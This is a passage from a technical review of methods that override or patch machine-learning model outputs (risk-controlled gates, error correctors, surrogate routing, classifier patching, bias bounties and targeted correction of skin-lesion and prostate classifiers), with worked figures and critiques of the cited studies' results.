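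The base policy was already cautious, choosing for each image the action with the best worst-case outcome across a set of plausible diagnoses. The team trained an image classifier on 70% of the data and used 10% to calibrate the base policy, 10% to set the override's threshold and 10% for testing. They repeated this with 20 random splits.

With a cutoff of 7, additional testing can never cause a serious loss, so it is an always-safe replacement.

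| Policy, 2% budget | Serious losses | Mean loss | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy alone | 4% | 0.53 | 0% |
| Override | 2% | 0.63 | 6% |
| Tests for everyone | 0% | 3.42 | not reported |

The override changed about 60 decisions per 1,000 patients and prevented about 20 serious losses. The mean loss rose from 0.53 to 0.63, because many of the extra tests had a moderate loss and only serious losses count towards the budget. An organisation that cares about total loss should therefore check it separately. The base policy already met a budget of 5%, so the algorithm changed no decisions at that level.

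Sending a random half of the patients for tests would also have halved the serious losses, but it would have raised the mean loss to about 2.0, by simple averaging. Joshi and colleagues compared their method with random switching in a harder setting, where no action was always safe and the budget was 10%. They used a more cautious base policy, and the replacement was the action with the lowest estimated chance of a serious loss. Both methods brought the risk to about 10%.

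| Cutoff for a serious loss | Risk of base policy | Switch rate, override | Switch rate, random | Mean loss, override | Mean loss, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 9% | 22% | 0.81 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 19% | 11% | 22% | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 24% | 16% | 19% | 0.61 | 0.67 |

The score helped most at a cutoff of 4, where the override made fewer than half as many changes as random switching. The override's mean loss was also lower than that of the base policy (1.23) or the replacement alone (1.01). At a cutoff of 2, the advantage was small. Based on the figures, the base policy and the replacement chose different actions for roughly 23% of images. Meeting the budget required changing 16%, most of the cases where they differed, so selecting changes by score could make little difference. In a simplified version with two diagnoses and two actions, the override changed 3% of decisions and random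 switching changed 4%.

The same calculation shows that the two policies agreed on at least two-thirds of the images. Those images all have a score of exactly zero, which violates the theorem's condition that scores have no ties. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the good results with imperfect replacements, which are experimental evidence that the algorithm works.

### Guaranteeing how many errors the gate catches

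A risk budget depends on how often the base model fails. *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees* (Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues, 2024) instead guarantees the share of errors the gate will catch. Its corrector approves or rejects each of a classifier's decisions, and a rejected case can go to a person or another model.

The corrector has a separate rule for each label the classifier can output. For the label "clear", the builder collects past cases the classifier wrongly labelled "clear". A function chosen in advance reduces each case's features to one number, with low values suggesting an error. The builder picks a design level a, such as 0.9, and sets the cutoff so that that fraction of the known errors falls at or below it. The corrector then rejects every new "clear" label at or below the cutoff.

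A new error may not resemble the known ones, so the guaranteed rate is lower than 90%. With m known errors, the corrector rejects a new error with probability at least

ρ(a, m) = max over η of (a − η)(1 − 2e^(−2mη²)).

Here η is an allowance for the difference between the sample and the population, and the second factor is a lower limit on the probability that the allowance is large enough. With a = 0.9 and m = 200, the best choice is η ≈ 0.11, which gives about 0.79 × 0.985 = 0.78, so the corrector catches at least 78% of errors. Having 2,000 known errors would raise this minimum to about 86%.

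The corresponding bound for correct outputs uses the share b of known correct outputs that fall at or below the cutoff. With k such outputs in total, the probability of wrongly rejecting a new correct one is at most

ψ(b, k) = min over η of (b + η + 2e^(−2kη²)).

If the cutoff rejects 15% of 1,000 known correct outputs, the limit on the share of new correct outputs rejected is about 21%. Suppose the classifier labels 1,000 new images "clear" and 100 of those labels are wrong. On average, the corrector then passes at least 78 of the wrong labels and at most 189 of the 900 right ones to the replacement. The result depends on the replacement, which these bounds do not cover.

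The 78% figure is pessimistic because the proof allows for every possible cutoff at once, but the design level fixes the cutoff's rank in advance, at the 180th lowest of 200 errors. If the new error is exchangeable with those 200, it is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined order. The same 200 errors therefore give at least a 180/201, or 89.6%, chance that the new error falls at or below the cutoff. Conformal risk control uses the same reasoning.

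Tyukin and colleagues tested their correctors on a classifier that identifies five types of Roman pottery from photographs of fragments. The classifier was right about 42% of the time on the test images. The correctors approved only 157 of its 887 answers, of which 108 (69%) were correct. For two of the five types, they approved a larger share of errors than the bound allowed: 58% of 12 errors against a limit of 39%, and 73% of 15 errors against a limit of 46%. Tyukin and colleagues attribute this to the small samples. But they also used the same data to fit the scoring functions and set the cutoffs, which the theorem does not allow, so the bounds did not strictly apply.

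### Limiting harm relative to a reference model

Sometimes the main concern is that the replacement will do worse than the model it replaces. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026) addresses this for an accurate but opaque reference model and a simpler model that takes less compute to run and is easier to inspect. A gate selects between them using only the input, so neither model has to run first.

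Degradation here is the simple model's absolute error minus the reference model's. If the true value is 90, the simple model predicts 87 and the reference model predicts 89, the degradation is 2. The user sets a tolerance for degradation, a limit α on the share of routed inputs that exceed it, and an acceptable chance δ that the true share is above α. For each threshold, the method calculates an upper bound on this share, using the same exact Clopper–Pearson bound used earlier for regions. It then picks the lowest threshold whose bound is at most α, since that routes the most inputs.

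Such a threshold may not exist. If a share π of all inputs is safe to route, the gate must pass safe inputs at least

(1 − π)(1 − α)/(πα)

times as often as unsafe ones. With a limit of 20%, this ratio is 0.88 when 82% of inputs are safe, so even routing everything is acceptable. When only 16% are safe, the ratio is 21. None of the gates managed this, and the method routed nothing.

Uddin and colleagues tested the method on 35 datasets, with a forest of 1,500 decision trees as the reference model and a single tree as the simple one. At the most generous tolerance and a 20% limit, the gate routed an average of 66% of inputs to the single tree, and 12% of those exceeded the tolerance. The method worked even though the gates ranked inputs poorly (median AUROC 0.59), mainly because most inputs were safe anyway.

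However, the search moves up from the lowest threshold and accepts the first one that passes, no matter how many failed before it. Each extra test is another chance to pass by luck. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) describes the correct procedure, which is to fix the order in advance and stop at the first failure. A gate would start with a cautious threshold and route more inputs until a test fails. The first threshold must still route enough calibration cases to be able to pass. With a 20% limit and 90% confidence, that is at least 11 cases, even if none is unsafe.

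The experiments do not settle how much the flaw matters. With δ set at 10%, the observed share exceeded a limit of 10% in 7 of the 34 combinations of dataset and tolerance in which the gate routed anything (21%). At a limit of 5%, the figure was 36%. But routing nothing counts as a success under the guarantee, so the 7 failures at the 10% limit are out of all 210 combinations, or 3%. The 21% is more relevant to someone whose gate does route inputs.

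Zhang and colleagues also compare a new model with the one already in use, group by group, and keep the old model unless the new one passes. The same test could compare a whole override with the unchanged base model. They distinguish finding no evidence of harm from finding evidence that any harm is within a tolerance. In a simulation with 32 groups of 512 cases, the new model was, in one group, slightly worse than the tolerance allowed. A rule that released the model unless harm was detected released it in 99.7% of trials. A rule that required evidence of acceptable performance in every group released it in 2.6%, within the 5% target. The second rule needs no correction for the number of groups, because every group has to pass.

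Such evidence takes a lot of data. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on images of digits, the new model never passed. If an override is exactly as accurate as the base model in each of eight groups, and the tolerance is a drop of five percentage points, their general formula gives a requirement of about 10,700 cases per group for an 80% chance of passing at the 5% level. A more precise test could require considerably fewer cases for an override, since the two systems' results are identical wherever the gate does not fire.

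### An average over cases

Expected-risk guarantees, such as the one from Joshi and colleagues, hold on average over both new cases and the calibration sets the builder might have drawn. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes this explicit for conformal risk control. A hospital, however, draws one calibration set and uses the resulting threshold for months.

Suppose the hospital has 999 calibration cases, an always-safe replacement and a 2% budget. The algorithm allows 19 serious losses, since (19 + 1)/1,000 = 2%. Over many calibration sets, the true risk of the chosen threshold averages 2%, but it exceeds 2% about 47% of the time and 2.8% about 5% of the time. If the hospital wants to be 95% sure that its own threshold is within budget, it should allow only 12 serious losses, which means overriding more often. Uddin and colleagues aim for this stricter guarantee.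 In Angelopoulos's image experiment, a method of this kind was noticeably more cautious than one that controlled only the average.

An average over cases can hide a group with a high risk, as can the population-wide coverage guarantees discussed earlier. Prinster and colleagues note that such guarantees suit the decision to deploy a system but are less informative about a particular action in a particular case. The remedy is again to calibrate separately for each group that has enough cases, such as images from portable machines.

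All of these methods also assume that the calibration cases resemble future ones. A new scanner or a change in the mix of patients can invalidate the guarantee even if the model and the gate stay the same. The builder must also fix the score and the replacement before looking at the calibration set. If the hospital sees a disappointing result, adjusts the error classifier and calibrates again on the same cases, it is again searching for a lucky result. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, testing 100 harmful candidates on the same data without correction led to a release in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the permitted error rate among the candidates reduced this to 3.0%.

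## Learning replacements for the error regions

A well-chosen threshold limits how often the combined system fails, but it cannot improve the replacement's answers. If no suitable replacement exists, the builder can train one, called a patch, on the labelled cases that revealed the base model's errors. A patch has an easier task than the base model because it only has to work where the gate fires, but it has far fewer cases to learn from.

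### Classifier patching

Kauschke and Fürnkranz introduced classifier patching for a model that stays the same while its inputs or their correct labels change. They assume that correct labels arrive in batches, some time after the base model has given its outputs. For each batch, the method has three steps:

1. Run the base model f on the batch and mark each output as right or wrong.
2. Train an error classifier on these marks. The parts of the input space where it predicts an error are the error regions R₁, R₂ and so on.
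3. For each region Rⱼ, train a patch rⱼ on all the cases that fall in it, using their correct labels.

The combined system then returns

h(x) = rⱼ(x) if x is in error region Rⱼ, and f(x) if x is in none of them.

The base model's output can also serve as an input to the error classifier and the patches.

The patch trains on every case in its region, including those the base model got right. Suppose the base model labels 40 portable images of patients over 80 "clear", and 16 of those patients have pneumonia. A patch trained on all 40 images can learn to tell the 16 from the other 24. If it were trained only on the 16 errors, every example would show pneumonia, so it would learn to answer "pneumonia" every time and would mislabel the other 24.

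The builder can use one error region or many. With a rule learner, each rule that predicts an error becomes a region with its own patch. Each patch has a narrower task but fewer cases to learn from. A random forest only predicts whether the base model is wrong, so there is one region, which may be scattered across the input space, and it gets one patch. Kauschke and Fürnkranz found that separate regions worked remarkably well on some problems but generally did no better than a single region. They used one region for their main results, with 100 trees each for the base model, the error classifier and the patch.

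### Results on altered digits and newsgroup posts

To test the method, Kauschke and Fürnkranz trained a base model and then changed the data. Four tests used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In one, the digits 3, 5, 7 and 9 appeared only after training, so the base model could never predict them and could classify at most about 60% of cases correctly. The other two tests involved classifying newsgroup posts into two broad topics, with posts from subtopics that the base model had not seen. Each test had 1,000 new cases in batches of ten, and the system predicted each batch before learning from it. The table shows accuracy late in the test, averaged over ten runs.

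| Change in the data | Base model alone | Patching | Best of three competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four digits appear for the first time | 59.4% | 81.9% | 43.8% |
| Four digits merge into one class | 70.7% | 86.7% | 48.1% |
| Images flipped in both directions | 24.6% | 74.2% | 45.0% |
| Two pairs of digits swap labels | 59.7% | 83.4% | 43.7% |
| Newsgroups, recreation or science | 67.2% | 73.1% | 65.1% |
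| Newsgroups, recreation or talk | 63.7% | 77.8% | 82.0% |

Patching improved on the base model in all six tests and beat the competing methods in five. In the other test, it lost to an online version of boosting, in which later models correct the mistakes of earlier ones.

Patching began with a trained model that was still right on many of the new cases, while its competitors started untrained. This was a large advantage when there were only 1,000 cases to learn from. But patching also kept every earlier batch in these tests, and Kauschke and Fürnkranz did not compare it with a new random forest retrained on all the accumulated cases. The results therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from the old model and how much from learning well from the new data.

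Learners that start from scratch can catch up with patching because they keep improving while the base model stays the same. On a stream of 140,000 digits, half of them flipped, the best competitor reached 93.6% and patching 91.4%, although the competitor had been 29 points behind in the short version of this test. Patching was also limited here to the latest eight batches, or 5,600 cases. It still finished ahead on some of the longer streams, including the one with new digits (93.2% against 90.9%).

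The gate also limits how accurate patching can be. The base model was wrong on about 76% of the flipped digits. If the error classifier misses 5% of those errors, the system loses 3.8 percentage points of accuracy, however good the patch is.

### Patches that read a network's inner layers

If the builder can see inside the base model, the patch can use features from an inner layer instead of the raw input. In *Towards Neural Network Patching*, Kauschke and Lehmann (2018) connected both the patch and the error classifier to an inner layer of a neural network, where the network had already turned pixels into more useful features. The patch and the classifier were each a small network with one hidden layer. Kauschke and Lehmann kept updating the same patch instead of training a new one for every batch.

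The patch was trained on all new cases, only on the base model's errors, or on those errors plus every case the error classifier flagged. With a gate that made no mistakes, training only on errors worked best, because the patch had a smaller problem to learn. With a real error classifier, it worked worst, because the gate also sent the patch cases that the base model had got right, and the patch's training data had contained no such cases.

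Kauschke and Lehmann also tested the patch without a gate, so that it answered every case. The table gives some of their results on handwritten digits and capital letters (36 characters). Each base network had learned only some of the characters before the rest appeared, and the accuracies are averages over the whole period after the new characters appeared.

| Base network alone | Patch on every case | Gate, patch trained on all cases | Gate, patch trained on errors and flagged cases | Gate, patch trained on errors only |
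|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21.6% | 85.4% | 84.6% | 84.6% | 82.4% |
| 54.0% | 89.7% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 85.0% |
| 64.5% | 91.1% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| 80.5% | 91.6% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 91.1% |
| 90.3% | 91.8% | 93.1% | 93.2% | 92.9% |

The gate helped only when the base network was still right on more than about 65% of cases. Below that level, the patch was so much better than the base network that the gate's mistakes outweighed its benefits. Most overrides involve a base model well above 65%, so the gate should usually be worth having, but comparing it with the patch alone is essential. If the patch alone does better, the organisation should replace the base model. Most of the gate's advantage came soon after the change, before the patch had learned much. By the end of the last test in the table, the best gated version was 0.1 points ahead of the patch alone (94.8% against 94.7%).

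Predicting where the patch would be wrong usually worked better than predicting where the base network would be wrong. Kauschke and Lehmann compared ten methods on ten data streams with three kinds of base network. Gates based on the patch's errors had the highest average accuracy in 7 of the 30 combinations, and gates based on the base network's errors in 4. One likely reason is that a small error classifier can learn a small patch's weaknesses more easily than a large network's. Gates based on the base network's errors did better when the base network was wrong on every new case, or when the data changed so quickly that the patch's weaknesses kept changing too. Each type of gate uses only one of the two error risks, whereas the best rule compares them.

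Retraining the whole base network gave or tied for the highest final accuracy in 12 of the 30 combinations, and did especially well with residual networks, a deep type of image network. Patching is therefore mainly for organisations that cannot retrain or that need a correction quickly.

Leaving the base network unchanged also preserves its old abilities in case the original conditions return. But Kauschke and Lehmann found that the error classifier no longer recognized the cases the base network handled reliably. When the data changed from flipped digits back to normal ones, it kept sending cases to the patch. Training the classifier on equal numbers of old and new cases solved this, but slightly lowered accuracy on the flipped digits.

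Kauschke's doctoral thesis, *Patching* (2019), developed the framework further, and *Publications of Sebastian Kauschke* lists a paper from the same year on using several patches together. A patent by Muller, Maxim and colleagues, *Patching Deployed Deep Neural Networks for Autonomous Machine Applications*, applies the idea to autonomous machines by training patch networks on the situations where the deployed network fails.

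### Patches that adjust the output

When the output is a number, a patch can add a correction instead of supplying a new answer. *HiPreNets* (2025) does this for networks that approximate mathematical functions. It finds the input with the largest error, trains a small network on the errors around it, and uses

f(x) + M·p(x)

inside that neighbourhood and f(x) outside it. M is the size of the largest error on the training data, and p(x) is always between −1 and 1. If the largest error was 0.02, the patch can therefore move an output by at most 0.02. Before p had this limit, the patch sometimes made corrections orders of magnitude too large on inputs that differed only slightly from its training data. The neighbourhood also had to be wide enough. The narrowest ones contained too few training points and brought no improvement.

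A correction can also be applied to all inputs first, followed by a patch for the remaining error. *ARC-STAR* (2026) trained a general correction for a frozen model that forecasts fluid flow, then divided each forecast area into 64 blocks. A few blocks contained most of the remaining error, so the paper proposes adding a local correction for them.

In *Safe Error Correction for Language Models*, Kishore (2026) used a small network without a gate to adjust the scores that a frozen language model gives to possible next tokens. A penalty during training keeps the result close to the original. On a 60-question exam, the language model answered 7 questions correctly on its own, 32 with the correction, and 50 after training with LoRA, a common method that adds small trainable components inside the model. But LoRA lowered the score on a general knowledge test from 62.5% to 32.0%, while the correction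 left it unchanged.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because all 60 exam questions were in the training data. Kishore also describes the penalty only for the correction network, so the penalty may explain part of the difference. Without a gate, any answer may change, so the total can stay the same even when some wrong answers become correct and some correct ones become wrong.

### Bias bounties

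Many companies pay outsiders who find security bugs in their software. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) applies this idea to inputs on which a model performs poorly. Anyone can submit a pair (g, r), where g is a rule that picks out a group of inputs and r is a model that makes fewer errors on that group than the current system. The submitter must supply the model as well as the group because some groups, such as blurry photographs, may be so difficult that no model could do better.

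If the improvement holds on labelled cases the submitter has not seen, the organiser puts the pair at the head of a decision list. For a new input, the system uses the model paired with the first group in the list that contains the input. If no group does, it uses the base model.

Each accepted pair lowers the overall error by the size of the group times the improvement within it. Let μ be the group's share of all cases. The current system's error rate is E_g inside the group and E_o outside it, so its overall error rate is

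μE_g + (1 − μ)E_o.

The new pair changes outputs only inside the group, where the error rate becomes E_r. The second term stays the same, and the overall error falls by exactly

μ(E_g − E_r).

In the earlier three-region example, region B contains 15% of the cases, and switching there lowers the error rate from 30% to 10%. The overall error rate therefore falls by 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, from 110 errors per 1,000 cases to 80.

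Requiring every accepted pair to lower the error rate by at least ε limits the number of updates, because the error rate cannot fall below zero. If the error starts at E₀, there can be at most E₀/ε updates. With a starting error of 11% and a minimum gain of half a percentage point, the list can have at most 22 entries. If payments are proportional to the gain, the organiser also knows the largest possible total payment in advance.

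An algorithm can also search for pairs of a group g and a replacement model r. Globus-Harris and colleagues count correcting an error as +1, introducing one as −1 and leaving the output unchanged as 0, then look for the pair with the highest total. For a given r, only cases where exactly one of the two models is right affect the total, so the search trains g to select those where r is right and the base model is wrong. The resulting group depends on both models' errors, whereas the regions in classifier patching depend only on the base model's.

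On income data from 13 US states, the search usually stopped after two to five rounds. Across 11 demographic groups in each state, its error rates averaged 1.8 points higher than those from training a patch for each group in turn. This is a fairly good result, since the search did not target those groups.

### When overrides conflict

Groups can overlap, so a new patch may undo the benefit of an earlier one. Suppose a hospital adds a patch for patients over 80 and later adds another for images from portable machines. The table shows the number of errors in 1,000 cases.

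| Stage | Over 80, fixed scanner (100) | Over 80, portable (100) | Others, portable (200) | Others, fixed scanner (600) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25 | 35 | 60 | 20 | 140 |
| After the patch for over-80s | 10 | 10 | 60 | 20 | 100 |
| After the patch for portable images | 10 | 25 | 15 | 20 | 70 |
| After the repair | 10 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 55 |

The portable patch is worth accepting because it reduces errors on portable images from 70 to 40. But it goes at the head of the list, so it also replaces the earlier patch on portable images of patients over 80, where the earlier patch was better. Errors among all patients over 80 rise from 20 to 35.

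To repair this, the organiser records which earlier version of the system did best on each group. If an update makes a group worse, a new entry at the start of the list returns that group to its best earlier version. In the example, patients over 80 return to the system as it was before the portable patch, and the total falls to 55. The entry only points to a place further down the list, so the system doesn't need a second copy of the old version. A repair may harm another group, which then needs its own repair, but each repair lowers the overall error and so counts towards the same limit on updates.

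Pointing to an earlier version of the list can work better than moving the group's own patch back to the top. In a test on New York employment data, the repairs for three racial groups pointed to a version from several rounds after their own patches were added. That version was more accurate on these groups than the patches trained only on their members, perhaps because those patches had too few training cases.

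The protection still allows a group's error rate to rise by up to ε/μ above its best earlier level, where ε is the minimum gain and μ is the group's share of cases. With ε at half a percentage point, the limit is 2.5 points for a group containing 20% of cases and 50 points for a group containing 1%, so the smaller group has hardly any protection. Groups that nobody has submitted have none. On income data from Oregon, patches for young and middle-aged people noticeably raised the error rate for Native Americans and Pacific Islanders, whose own patch had not yet been added.

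The order of submissions also affects the results. When Globus-Harris and colleagues presented the same 11 groups in two orders, the system accepted patches for men and for women in one order but rejected both in the other. The final overall error rates differed by 0.04 points, but the error rates for Black people differed by 6.5 points. An organisation that cares about particular groups should therefore check each group's error rather than rely on the overall error.

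### Checking thousands of submissions

A submitter who can try again and again may eventually find a pair that passes by luck. The framework limits this by revealing only whether each pair passed. Since few pairs can ever pass, the answers disclose little about the hidden cases. For U submissions and an acceptable chance δ of any serious mistake, a sufficient number of hidden cases is

n = 65 ln(2U/δ)/ε³.

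The checker accepts a pair if its measured gain is at least ¾ε. With this many cases, every accepted pair has a true gain of at least ½ε, and every rejected pair has a true gain below ε.

With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, 1,000 submissions require about 86 million labelled cases. Increasing the number of submissions to a million raises this requirement by only 65%. These figures come from a worst-case bound, and a real competition may succeed with far fewer cases, but it would then lack the guarantee.

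### Bounties in the classroom

In 2022, Globus-Harris and colleagues tried the method with 83 students in 36 teams. One of the most successful teams reduced the error from 27.96% to 16.68% in 15 updates. Its first two groups were men and women, which together included everyone in the data. Those two updates in effect replaced the base model, which no longer supplied any outputs, and brought the error to 16.98%. The other 13 updates lowered it by only 0.3 percentage points.

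Some of those later gains could easily be due to chance. The figures for accountants and auditors with a 40-hour week match a group of 222 people in which errors fell from 64 to 62. The students also saw the error on the hidden cases after every attempt, because the event did not use the protections against overfitting.

*Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger competition that followed in 2023. Forty-five teams had about a month to improve a shared model that predicted people's incomes. They submitted 6,914 pairs, 20 of which became part of the shared model. One team automated its search and made nearly half of the submissions, which delayed everyone else's in the queue.

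Each team's submissions also went into a separate model for that team. The shared model had a mean squared error of 17,010.49 on the final test, compared with 17,012.32 for the best team's own model. A difference of about 0.01% in a single competition is not evidence that combining the teams' work usefully improved the predictions.

The competition showed that repairs matter in practice. Some late submissions covered the whole dataset and improved average performance, but each triggered repairs because earlier patches still did better on their own groups. People chose groups more successfully than algorithms did, with about 26% of manually chosen pairs passing, compared with 14% of automated ones. The minimum gain was hard to set. When the organisers replayed the submissions with a higher minimum, the final model was worse, and with a lower one it overfit.

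In Twitter's 2021 public bias bounty on its image-cropping program, a panel judged written entries instead of accepting patches automatically. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) notes that participants could submit images and see the resulting crops and scores, but got little insight into how the program worked. It found no published results from a 2022 challenge by the nonprofit Bias Buccaneers. The evidence for accepting patches automatically therefore comes mostly from students working with census data.

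### Choosing where the replacement comes from

A patch is only one possible replacement. The alternatives differ in how much labelled data they need, how long they take and what the organisation has to trust.

| Replacement | Data needed | Time for each switch | What the organisation has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Labelled cases from the region for training, and others for testing | Usually very short | That new cases resemble the few it learned from |
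| Larger or specialised model | Labelled cases from the region for testing only | Short, but often with a fee | That it does not fail on the same cases, and that its owner does not change it |
| Fixed safe action | None for training, but an agreed cost for each outcome | Almost none, though the action may cause delays later | That the action really is safe |
| Person | A record of that person's answers on similar cases | Minutes or longer | That the person stays accurate as the workload grows |

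A patch suits a region that recurs often and has a clear pattern. Once the builder can describe the region, collecting data takes less work because only inputs inside it need labels. If the region covers 5% of inputs, the hospital has to look through about 10,000 images to find 500 for the patch, but a radiologist labels only those 500. Patches from outsiders need extra scrutiny because the organisation has to run somebody else's code. In the 2023 competition, submissions ran in an isolated environment without internet access.

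Another existing model is the easiest option to try, because the builder only has to test it. A model that is worse overall can still help, as with the model for reading text in images that Gao and colleagues used. A larger model may still fail on the same inputs as the base model, particularly if both learned from similar data, so the builder should compare the two on the error region.

Fixed actions work best when switches are rare and errors are very serious. Some are always safe, which the exact risk guarantee requires, but using the same action for every case soon becomes expensive, as testing everyone did in the chest X-ray experiment. For some errors, the base model's second-choice answer can also serve as a replacement, which requires no new model.

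A person can handle regions with too few cases to train a patch, but their time is limited. If a hospital processes 2,000 images a day and overrides 15% of them, reviewing those images at three minutes each adds 15 hours of radiologist work a day. The hospital would have to employ more radiologists or raise the threshold.

An organisation can use different replacements in different regions and change them over time. The hospital might begin by sending every case in a new region to a radiologist, whose readings then become training data for a patch. The radiologist should read at least some of those images without seeing the base model's label, or the readings may repeat its mistakes. These cases would come only from where the gate already fires, so they could improve the replacement there but would not reveal new error regions.

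## Redirecting only the most harmful errors

If a program mistakes one harmless type of mole for another, the patient probably won't be harmed, but if it labels a melanoma harmless, the patient may die. An override can target the more dangerous errors by changing an output only when the base model seems to have put a case on the wrong side of an important boundary, such as benign versus malignant.

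*Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, by Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, describes an override of this kind. The override replaces an output with the base model's most likely answer on the other side of the boundary. The paper calls same-side errors "human-like" and boundary-crossing errors "non-human", since people seldom confuse a cat with a dog. It acknowledges that people do make some of the "non-human" errors on skin lesions.

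### Two classifiers and three outcomes

The base model outputs a probability for each of several classes, and the builder sorts the classes into two groups. For skin lesions, the groups are malignant (melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis) and benign (four other diagnoses, including ordinary moles, or nevi). Two classifiers, each a set of boosted decision trees, take the base model's probabilities as input. The error classifier predicts whether the base model is wrong. If it predicts an error, the severity classifier predicts whether the base model's answer and the true class are in different groups.

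Suppose the base model gives a lesion a probability of 0.46 for melanoma, 0.25 for basal cell carcinoma, 0.20 for nevus and 0.09 for benign keratosis. Its output is "melanoma", and the system can respond in three ways:

- If the error classifier predicts that the output is right, the system returns "melanoma".
- If the prediction is a same-side error, the system still returns "melanoma", because the base model's second guess might be worse.
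- If the prediction is a boundary-crossing error, the system returns "nevus", the likeliest benign class. It skips basal cell carcinoma, which is likelier but also malignant.

Moving an output to the other side of the boundary always removes a boundary-crossing error if there was one. The new label may still be wrong, for instance if the lesion is a benign keratosis, but the error is then milder. If the original output was on the correct side, the move creates a boundary-crossing error. These changes therefore reduce the number of boundary-crossing errors only if more than half of the changed outputs were on the wrong side.

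This is a good reason for a cautious gate like the one Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates chose. They prioritized precision and accepted that the gate would miss most errors, because they argue that a gate tuned to catch more would make too many false corrections.

### Results on pets, skin lesions and prostate tissue

The base model in all three tests was a ResNet-50, a standard image network. For the pet test, it learned to recognize 12 cat breeds and 25 dog breeds from 7,393 photographs, and the test set contained 500 web photographs of each breed. The skin images came from ISIC 2018, a public collection with 10,015 training images. The prostate images came from SICAPv2 and show small patches of tissue that are either non-cancerous or have one of three grades of cancer.

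The table gives each classifier's quality as a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random ones.

| | Pets | Skin lesions | Prostate tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 18,500 | 1,512 | 2,122 |
| MCC, error classifier | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| MCC, severity classifier | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy before and after | 76.9%, 77.6% | 79.2%, 83.5% | 68.4%, 69.2% |
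| Boundary-crossing errors before and after | 1,843, 1,702 | 220, 145 | 191, 167 |
| Same-side errors before and after | 2,437, 2,435 | 94, 105 | 479, 487 |

Accuracy rose in every test, and the two classifiers added less than 2% to the running time. But the gain was large only for skin lesions, where 64 more images received the right label, compared with 16 more in the prostate test.

The study also included a ResNet-50 trained to label skin lesions only as "benign" or "malignant". It made this distinction correctly for 89.4% of lesions, compared with 85.4% for the original base model and 90.4% for the override. An organisation that can train a new model could therefore get about four-fifths of the override's improvement this way, but it would lose the specific diagnoses.

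It is not entirely clear which skin images the test used. The study describes them as a random 15% of the collection, which would be 1,502 images rather than 1,512. The official ISIC 2018 test set has exactly 1,512 images, according to *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022). If the study used that set, the result is more convincing, because those images come from six countries and are separate from the training collection.

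### Which dangerous errors fell

The count of boundary-crossing errors combines false alarms with missed cancers. The study's own breakdown separates them:

| Error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Benign skin lesion labelled malignant | 153 | 75 |
| Malignant skin lesion labelled benign | 67 | 70 |
| Benign prostate tissue labelled malignant | 55 | 52 |
| Malignant prostate tissue labelled benign | 136 | 115 |
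| Cat labelled as a dog | 848 | 705 |
| Dog labelled as a cat | 995 | 997 |

On skin lesions, the whole improvement came from fewer false alarms. There were 97 errors on malignant lesions both before and after, so all 64 additional correct labels were for benign lesions. Missed cancers rose by three, so at least three malignant lesions that the base model had placed on the malignant side moved to the benign side. That rise could easily be chance, but missed cancers certainly did not fall by the 34% that the combined count suggests.

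On prostate tissue, the override reduced missed cancers by 21. Both classifiers treat a missed cancer and a false alarm as the same kind of mistake, so which of the two falls depends on the data.

The study's explanation for the rise in same-side errors fits the prostate results, but the same breakdown casts doubt on it for skin lesions. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates consider the rise a good sign because a cancer that the base model labelled benign may now have the wrong malignant label instead. On skin lesions, however, same-side errors fell from 30 to 27 on malignant cases and rose from 64 to 78 on benign ones, so the milder errors there were mostly former false alarms.

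Average severity per error can mislead in a similar way. In *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021) found that several image classifiers had improved this average largely by making additional mild errors. If a model makes ten errors of severity 4 and then ten more of severity 1, the average falls from 4 to 2.5, although all the original errors remain. Averaging over all cases, including the correct ones, avoids this problem.

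### The verdict under unequal costs

Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, point out that accuracy treats false positives and false negatives as equally costly. A single count of boundary-crossing errors does the same. Suppose instead that one missed cancer is as bad as w false alarms. The skin override then changes the total cost by

3w − 78,

which is negative, and so an improvement, only if w is below 26.

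| False alarms equal to one missed cancer | Cost before | Cost after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 | 145 | −34% |
| 4 | 421 | 355 | −16% |
| 19 | 1,426 | 1,405 | −1% |
| 26 | 1,895 | 1,895 | 0% |
| 49 | 3,436 | 3,505 | +2% |

These ratios are realistic. *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis (PROVE-AI study)* treats thresholds between 2% and 20% as relevant when deciding whether to biopsy a possible melanoma. A threshold of 20% implies that missing one melanoma is as bad as 4 unnecessary biopsies, 5% implies 19, and 2% implies 49. The break-even ratio of 26 corresponds to a threshold of about 3.7%, so doctors using thresholds within this range could disagree about whether this override helps. The malignant class also includes lesions less dangerous than melanoma, which would favour a lower ratio. The prostate override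 reduced both kinds of error, so it helps at any ratio.

*Risk-Calibrated Learning* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026), a companion paper on retraining, does distinguish the two directions of error. It calls a malignant lesion labelled benign a "fatal" error and penalises it four times as heavily as a false alarm. Compared with a standard training method, this reduced a ResNet-50's fatal errors on ISIC 2018 from 121 to 56, but raised false alarms from 176 to 252 and lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 76.1%. The override instead increased fatal errors and reduced false alarms.

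### Weaknesses in the design

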